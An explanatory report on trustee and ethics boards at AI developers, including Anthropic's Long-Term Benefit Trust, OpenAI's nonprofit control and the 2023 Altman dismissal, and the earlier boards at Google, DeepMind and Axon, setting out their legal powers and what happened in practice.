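# Independent trustee boards at AI developers: purpose, membership and power over commercial decisions

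## What is a trustee board, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A trustee board is a group of people outside a company's management, with no stake in its profits, whose job is to protect the company's stated mission. Its legal form varies from company to company. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the commercial company and has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with a say over releases. Google, its laboratory DeepMind, and the Taser maker Axon had earlier tried ethics boards.

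Trustee boards exist for decisions such as whether to release a model that would sell well but poses a risk nobody has yet fixed. For example, the developer's own tests might show that the model is good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic faced something like this in spring 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave access selectively. In a letter in the company's October 2026 prospectus (the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares), the founders wrote that holding back its most capable model meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026).

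No law specified how far Anthropic had to reduce cybersecurity risks. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, the rules it examined require developers of general-purpose models to reduce these risks but don't say by how much or how to measure the reduction. It found Anthropic's choices reasonable but added that the next company's might not be.

### Who decides in an ordinary company

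Suppose the developer with the hacking-capable model is an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which normally appoints the chief executive and usually directs the people who manage the business instead of managing it itself. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, unless the board has kept that decision for itself. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can, with a few exceptions, remove any director or the entire board without giving a reason. A director who thinks the release is reckless therefore has to persuade a majority of the board, and shareholders who dislike the result can vote out the directors who supported it.

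Investors have even more direct influence over a young company funded by venture capital. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture firms usually insist on board seats, often hold most of the votes between them, and use the board to influence who runs the company and what it spends. In one case it cites, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the startup NetScaler and the founder with 3%.

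Shareholders can also sue. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interest of the people or purpose they serve, and in an ordinary corporation that means the shareholders. Under Delaware law, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors may weigh other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests. This still leaves room for caution. A model that helps criminals rob banks could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a regulatory investigation, and a board could hold it back on those grounds alone. But the rule does not let directors hold back a model to prevent harm that would not affect the company's finances.

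Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, which also ties their interests to those of shareholders. When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not take a side in the old debate about whether directors may consider anyone other than shareholders. It argued that because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, everyone who can punish directors has a shareholder's interests, whatever else directors are free to consider.

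### The costs that no contract covers

The designers of Anthropic's trust justify it by pointing to externalities, which are harms or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can demand prices and terms that reflect what the dealings cost them. The general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge for the risks it bears. For example, a bank that buys access to the hacking-capable model can ask for a discount or a guarantee, or walk away, but a hospital whose records are stolen with the model's help had no part in the deal.

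The ordinary arrangement therefore serves people outside it worse as externalities grow. Anthropic thinks AI's externalities may be larger than any before. It lists national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with enormous benefits to health and safety.

The case for a trustee board also depends on gaps in law and social norms. Other industries with large externalities face laws that make them pay for the harm or stop causing it, but in Anthropic's view, the rules and norms around AI have not yet caught up. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, give the same reason in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. On this argument, a trustee board substitutes for an outside constraint that does not exist. If legislators set the acceptable level of risk for a model capable of hacking, much of the case for leaving that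 decision to trustees would disappear.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that somebody should speak for the public inside the company. It doesn't show that people chosen by the company will do so, and Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

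Anthropic expects the trustees to intervene in extreme events, not in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It holds that public benefit and commercial success agree in most day-to-day decisions. Its example of the trustees' role is making sure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risk instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. But a release that the sales staff regard as ordinary commercial strategy may be an extreme event to whoever ran the hacking tests. Anthropic also believes that it can do effective safety research only if it builds frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them, so a trustee devoted to the mission could in good conscience vote for the profitable option. An outsider therefore cannot always see when financial pressure conflicts with the mission.

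### What a public benefit corporation adds

A first remedy is to change directors' legal duties. Delaware has allowed this since 2013 through the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. OpenAI's commercial company has also been a PBC since October 2025.

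The directors with the hacking-capable model no longer have to justify every reason for caution by its effect on the share price. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, confirmed this in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, its first ruling on the fiduciary duties of directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). The court held that directors of a traditional corporation act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization," while PBC directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests.

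But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not rank or weight the three interests, and a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. In *Drakes Landing*, a PBC short of money took a loan from two existing investors on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85% once they converted the debt into shares. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the claims. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, the court read the "sound judgment" test as excluding only corporate waste. (Simmerman is also one of the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust.) On that reading, a board could very probably have either released or withheld the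 hacking-capable model without breaching its duty, provided it had informed itself first.

The public also cannot enforce the balancing requirement in court. PBC directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The hospital with the stolen records cannot sue on this basis unless it is a large investor. The company must report on its public benefit to shareholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic acknowledged, when explaining why PBC status was not enough for its purposes, that this status lets directors legally weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable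 to the public for how they weigh it.

### How a trust fills the gap, and how far

Anthropic issued a special class of shares, Class T, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) so that the trust could elect directors. Delaware law lets a company give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Venture investors use the same arrangement to secure their board seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Class T shares as having no economic rights, so the holder gains nothing when profits rise.

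The LTBT is a purpose trust. In a normal trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they do it badly. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries and exists to pursue an aim, which for the LTBT mirrors Anthropic's own mission. Its trustees owe their fiduciary duty to that purpose. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, leaves enforcement of the purpose to an "enforcer" whom the trust's terms or the court appoints. Someone with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint one, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The LTBT's trust agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings. The public therefore cannot sue the directors over the balance they strike, or the trustees who choose the directors, and must rely on the trustees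 having no financial reason to ignore its interests.

This is why financial disinterest matters so much. A financially disinterested trustee holds no shares in the company and draws no pay that rises with its profits. This standard is stricter than the one for PBC directors, whose statute also uses the word "disinterested" but lets them own shares in the company without that alone counting as a conflict of interest. Trustee boards meet the stricter standard to different degrees. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company it oversees, and many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

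### Four grades of power

To call a body "independent" is to describe its members and leaves open what they can do. The powers of trustee boards come in roughly four grades:

- To advise. The LTBT's trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on how to reduce the risks of AI, and the leaders may decline the advice.
- To be told in advance. As holders of the Class T shares, the same trustees receive notice before the board takes certain steps that could materially change the business.
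- To choose directors. The LTBT can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.
- To block a decision. OpenAI's SSC can halt the release of a model even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The stronger of these powers do not necessarily include the weaker ones. A body that chooses directors has influence over everything the company does, but only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the powers in Anthropic's prospectus, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive but can elect and remove directors who could. If the trustees objected to the hacking-capable model, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them before the launch. A body with a veto could block the launch the same day, but would have no say in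 whether the company then cut the safety team's budget. Advance notice seems weak next to either power, but without it a body may learn of a launch too late to veto it.

It can also be unclear which grade applies. When asked who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model, Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board.

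### Power on paper, in practice and on record

A board's legal power is what the statute, the charter and the trust agreement entitle it to do. Its practical power is what it could carry out despite opposition from, among others, managers who control the information, staff who can leave, and investors and suppliers who can withdraw money or computing capacity. The difference was visible in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's right to dismiss him was not in doubt, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The Harvard Law Review, in *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, attributes his return to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace.

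Recorded use, the third category, is what outsiders can establish that a board has actually done. It is the best evidence of practical power, but there is little of it, partly because these companies do not have to make very much public, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker. An empty record is also hard to interpret. If a committee has never halted a release, its members may be unwilling to, or managers may know that they would and bring them only models that will pass. It is just as easy to give a board too much credit. Anthropic, which has a trustee board, held back a lucrative model, but the board may have had nothing to do with that decision, since founders and managers can be cautious of their own accord.

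### Constraint or reassurance

People who have studied trustee boards expect very different things from them. One view is that a board constrains the company, because managers will make some decisions differently if trustees can replace directors or stop a release. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." The Columbia Law Review essay *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, which takes Anthropic as its opening example, gives a more general reason to think this can work: shareholder control is not the only way to keep managers from running a business badly. Some critics agree that the constraint is real and object to it for that reason. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profits and then let "self-appointed mission guardians"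 decide how much of the profit to give up.

On the other view, a trustee board mainly provides reassurance. It calms the public, helps to recruit and keep staff who worry about safety, and gives regulators a reason to wait, but changes commercial decisions little. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have quite different legal structures, and concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece from Basis Point Insight, goes further and calls AI companies' use of public benefit corporation status "ethics-washing," a show of accountability that spares them closer oversight.

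On this second view, the problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and lax legal safeguards, and the Harvard Law Review suggested that this might already have happened to some extent at OpenAI. Even if founders sincerely intend to honor the trust agreement, their successors can erode the mission by finding a good reason to ship each release.

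## What became of the ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon?

Google, DeepMind and Axon tried ethics boards before Anthropic announced its trust, and their experience is some of the best evidence on whether such boards constrain a company or only reassure people. Most of these boards could only advise. The exception, a board at DeepMind, reportedly had much stronger powers, but outsiders know almost nothing about it.

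### Google's advisory council

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a charter for its research and products. The following March it named eight outsiders to advise it on hard cases under that charter, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It called the group the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a published report on the discussions. (Kent Walker was Google's head of global affairs.)

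Five members were academics, in fields from mathematics to philosophy. The other three were the chief executive of a startup working on automation for energy and defense, the former American diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Walker said the council's job was to provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work," and Google remained free to ignore them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), he said Google already vetted its AI projects carefully. It had chosen not to supply face recognition, for example, and had released a lip-reading algorithm after judging that the benefits outweighed the risks. Still, the members expected real work. Bryson (2019) wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that they were going to spend a whole day stress-testing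 a proposed policy on face recognition. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them.

The meeting never took place. On April 1, Google employees published a letter demanding that the company remove Kay Cole James from its AI ethics council. She had called transgender women "biological males," as Business Insider reported. The employees accused Google of valuing "proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people." MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) counted almost a thousand signatures that day, some from academics and people elsewhere in the industry. The copy in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Google employees. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, left the council, saying he did not think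 it was "the right forum for me."

On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the top of the same blog post: "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted." Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) mentions controversy over several members, not only James.

Because the council never advised on a product, nobody can say whether Google would have taken its advice. The episode is more useful as evidence about how members are appointed. Google had picked all eight people itself, so an objection to one of them was also an objection to Google, and there was no independent appointing body to defend or replace her. The employees had no formal say, yet within three days Google did more than they had asked.

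### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders had sought a safeguard much earlier. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, the deal included an ethics board. Three years later, the Guardian published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the fullest account, drawing on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. According to one person familiar with the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program able to do intellectual tasks as well as a human or better, whenever DeepMind might create it. The same person said the agreement had solid legal force. Neither company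 had publicly named the board's members, but another source said they included all three DeepMind founders. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days."

If this account is right, the board had more formal power than Google's council, the health reviewers or Axon's board, because it would have controlled a technology outright. But that power began only with AGI, and it is unclear from Hodson's account who would decide that AGI had arrived. There is no public record of the board deciding anything. If the founders did sit on it, it was not a trustee board, because they managed the company and had money at stake. Hodson puts the shares of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, at around £100 million. The agreement looks mainly like a way to protect DeepMind's managers from Google, and any protection for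 the public would have depended on those managers.

### The reviewers of DeepMind's health work

DeepMind's other board worked publicly. In February 2016 the company founded DeepMind Health to build tools for Britain's National Health Service hospitals, and announced an Independent Review Panel of nine people from medicine, technology and public life. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran the health unit, wrote that he had not known any of the panelists beforehand and wanted people who could be angry and critical. "We need people like that, to yell at us," he wrote.

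The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could not stop a project, but the terms set out in its first report (2017) gave it unusual freedom. The reviewers had £50,000 a year from DeepMind, hired whichever experts they liked and chose their own subjects. They signed no secrecy agreement and could talk to the press freely. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents. At first they took no pay, as a sign of independence.

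The reviewers' first test was a transfer of patient data. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The reviewers commissioned a lawyer, who found that DeepMind had acted only on the hospital's behalf and had breached neither its contracts nor patients' confidence. The day before the reviewers published their report, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. The reviewers criticized the original agreement between the hospital and DeepMind as unclear. They also hired a security firm to examine the software and the data center, and published its findings. The firm found 11 weaknesses, none rated worse than medium.

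The panel's scrutiny was real, but the most important correction came from elsewhere. DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced their unclear agreement in November 2016, after criticism in *New Scientist* and other media and eight months before the panel's first report. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, the panel's chair, Huppert, credited the panel with improving the clinical evidence that DeepMind gathered and the way it involved patients.

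In the second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) complained that nobody outside DeepMind Health knew how it meant to make money, and warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda. The panel also worried that hospitals could become locked into its systems. It asked how far the unit could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break a promise, or if a new chief executive wanted to do so. Much of what the panel valued was voluntary and went beyond the law. "Could this all be ended?" it asked, and it urged the company to find ways to make its public commitments last.

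In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the health unit would move to Google. According to Hodson, the company gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel ended when the unit left DeepMind.

People close to the panel disagreed about its value. One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because, several people told Hodson, he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. (DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this.) The changes in the 2018 report did not include those powers. They introduced a fee of £6,157 a year and fixed terms, but also gave DeepMind five working days' notice of most publications and the final decision on new reviewers. Huppert responded to Bracken's criticism by citing the reviewers' right to speak openly, which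 he considered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected.

There are also two explanations of why the panel ended, and both may be true. The first is administrative. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* quotes a person close to the situation who described the panel as a structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity," which it would no longer be. The second is that the parties fell out. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported disputes over the panel's access to information, the force of its recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. A reorganization explains why the old panel lapsed, but Google could have set up a new one for the larger unit, and Huppert wrote that neither of the units that inherited the work used an equivalent.

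Huppert called the result "a mixed bag," partly because the reviewers had not agreed to keep information confidential and so could not be told about confidential matters at the Alphabet level. This left them badly placed to see a merger coming, although they had identified what Alphabet might do as the main risk. Board members who sign secrecy agreements would learn more but could tell the public less.

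### The talks on a separate legal structure

For several years DeepMind's founders sought a structure for the whole laboratory that its owner could not simply override, as the reviewers had wanted for the health unit. One idea was to make DeepMind a nonprofit in legal form, because no single company should control such powerful AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Verge Today. Google ended the negotiations in April 2021, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Verge Today reported that oversight went to a council made up mostly of senior Google executives.

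Google had the stronger position in these talks because it was DeepMind's only shareholder and covered its losses, which were £282 million in 2017. Besides the ethics agreement, Hodson thought DeepMind had leverage from the loyalty of researchers who felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and from the favorable publicity its successes brought. These could make Google cautious, but neither gave anyone a legal right to refuse an instruction.

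### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces. Its AI Ethics Board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, and worked with the company for about four years. The board was purely advisory, but Axon had promised to consult it. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said its operating principles required Axon to do so before an announcement like the one that ended the board.

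For some time, Axon's ethics board influenced what the company sold, even though its role was advisory. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to persuade Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The members added that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

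The board's hardest case was a drone that carried a Taser, which it considered for more than a year. In spring 2022, Axon wanted to run a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began to write a public report.

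On June 2, less than ten days after the shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, to be activated using cameras and AI surveillance. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith argued in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety.

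Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it, and opposition to Taser drones as such cannot explain every resignation. In their statement, the nine accepted that they were "advisory only" but objected to the scale of the surveillance and to Smith going ahead without the consultation Axon had promised them.

Axon paused the program as nine members of its ethics board publicly resigned. The board's vote had not stopped Smith, but he now faced the resignations and widespread alarm at his plan. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the pause.

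In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice president. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year." The Markup could not find its reports or operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone, that the idea was at an early stage and that it had no such product for sale.

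### What gave these boards any force

Google, DeepMind and Axon each created the board meant to oversee it, and Google and Axon could ignore or close theirs without legal consequences. The boards gave advice, and Axon also promised to consult its board, but only Axon could enforce that promise. Apart from a contract that may have backed DeepMind's board, the boards depended on the companies' goodwill and on publicity.

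Axon followed its ethics board's advice as long as the company's leaders did not care too much about the outcome. It gave up facial recognition, which must have cost it something, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, had wanted the Taser drone for years. In a 2019 book he imagined one stopping a gunman at a daycare center. A board that can only advise is likely to be overruled on the projects a chief executive cares about most.

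Publicity was the stronger of the two, and an advisory board's strongest act was to resign in public. At Axon, the resignations coincided with a pause that the vote had not achieved. After Bracken left DeepMind, the reviewers still lacked the powers he had asked for. But members can resign only once, and they then lose access to the company's plans. Axon's members had valued that access because it let them warn the public and legislators early. The nine who resigned continued their criticism in a January 2023 report on the risks of Taser drones, but by then they were outsiders and a company executive led Axon's new council.

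Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop."

### Internal councils at other developers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* now describes a system of internal review, in which a Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King chair it, and co-founder Shane Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council. These executives know the technology better than most outsiders would and can step in early in a project. But they review their own company's work, so neither council is an independent trustee board.

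DeepMind's separation from the rest of Google has come into question again. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to a chair role. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this, and Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. In 2018 the health reviewers had asked what a new chief executive could undo. For the laboratory as a whole, the public evidence of continued separation is still mostly the company's assurance.

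Microsoft and Meta have used other arrangements. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advised the company's leadership on AI, and Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board shows that a large technology company can accept binding outside decisions, but letting outsiders decide whether a post stays up is a much smaller concession than letting them decide whether a model goes on sale.

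Hassabis has argued for oversight from outside the company. In July 2026, shortly before he stepped back, he proposed an American standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A commentary on the proposal, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, compares the body to FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, and argues that it would still need a government supervisor, as FINRA has in the SEC.

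## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

Unlike the ethics boards at Google and Axon, which could only advise, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive. It did so in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a commercial company, OpenAI LP, underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and the nonprofit got anything above it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Later caps were lower multiples of much larger sums. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in total. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*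 (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that its 2023 terms set a target of $92 billion, about seven times as much, which would grow by 20% a year from 2025.

The nonprofit kept control through a small company that it wholly owned. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that this company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, meaning it ran the business while the other partners supplied money. The company also managed OpenAI LLC, a subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49%. Microsoft therefore owned almost half of the subsidiary but had no vote on the board that governed it.

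The directors owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, which was to build AGI that benefits humanity. Investors and employees accepted in writing that this purpose came before profit and that the company might never make a profit. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." Under OpenAI's rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict.

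Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET.

### November 17 to 22, 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. The notice from OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and no examples. The directors named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Brockman was supposed to stay on as president but quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen report that he said Murati was the only manager who had known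 in advance.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either. In his first public statement, which Microsoft (2023) posted that day, he said the company remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team."

When the board dismissed Altman, a group of investors led by Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and might now fall through. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, which would have come to about $1.3 million for each of OpenAI's 770 or so employees if all of it had gone to them, although other shareholders could sell too. Fortune (2023) pointed out that investors who threatened to pull out of the sale gave employees a reason to leave, or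 at least threaten to, unless Altman returned.

By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing the papers for a new company for people leaving OpenAI. Reporters heard the same day that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman back, but no deal followed. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and that evening Altman agreed to join Microsoft. Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there "together with colleagues." *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court in 2026 that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

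On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports 747 signatures out of 770 employees by the end of the day. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700, or about 95%. The signers said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces, they called the directors incompetent and accused them of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

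Losing the support of Murati and Sutskever hurt the board most. Murati, whom the directors had put in charge three days earlier, signed the letter. Sutskever, whose vote had given the independent directors their majority, said he regretted his part, which left only Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo holding out. He later voted to reinstate Altman.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined as chair alongside Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee." Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman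 Returns* that the share sale went ahead at the same valuation.

Nobody had taken away the old board's legal power. Taylor later testified that the outgoing directors had, technically, appointed the new ones.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Both men had joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman, so they had some interest in the settlement appearing justified. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private (OODA Loop, 2024).

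OpenAI published the summary when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors' public notice had described their reasons accurately, and that dismissing Altman was within their "broad discretion." But it found that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected their decision to destabilize the company.

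WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It said the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. If that is right, the episode is not evidence of what happens when a trustee board tries to stop a dangerous model and the company resists.

Safety concerns may still have contributed to the dismissal. Toner wrote shortly afterwards that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (quoted by Aprill and colleagues). A board cannot judge whether products are safe if it cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it, and this board had not always heard about launches beforehand. According to Luciano-Adams, the directors also cited concerns about safety protocols. That is hard to reconcile fully with WilmerHale's finding, and outsiders cannot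 determine whether safety played a part without the full report.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasoning comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. Over three weeks in spring 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, heard from most of the people involved in the dismissal.

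The testimony about the dismissal is sworn, but no court has decided whose version is correct. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury at the trial found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust.

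Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, according to courtroom reporting by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor rather than to any single act. Sutskever had spent a year gathering evidence that Altman was dishonest, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he helped draft a memo to the board. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

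McCauley testified that she joined the board in 2018 believing that the nonprofit could resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the design relied on managers to keep the directors informed, and by 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it depended on him for much of the information it needed to make that decision.

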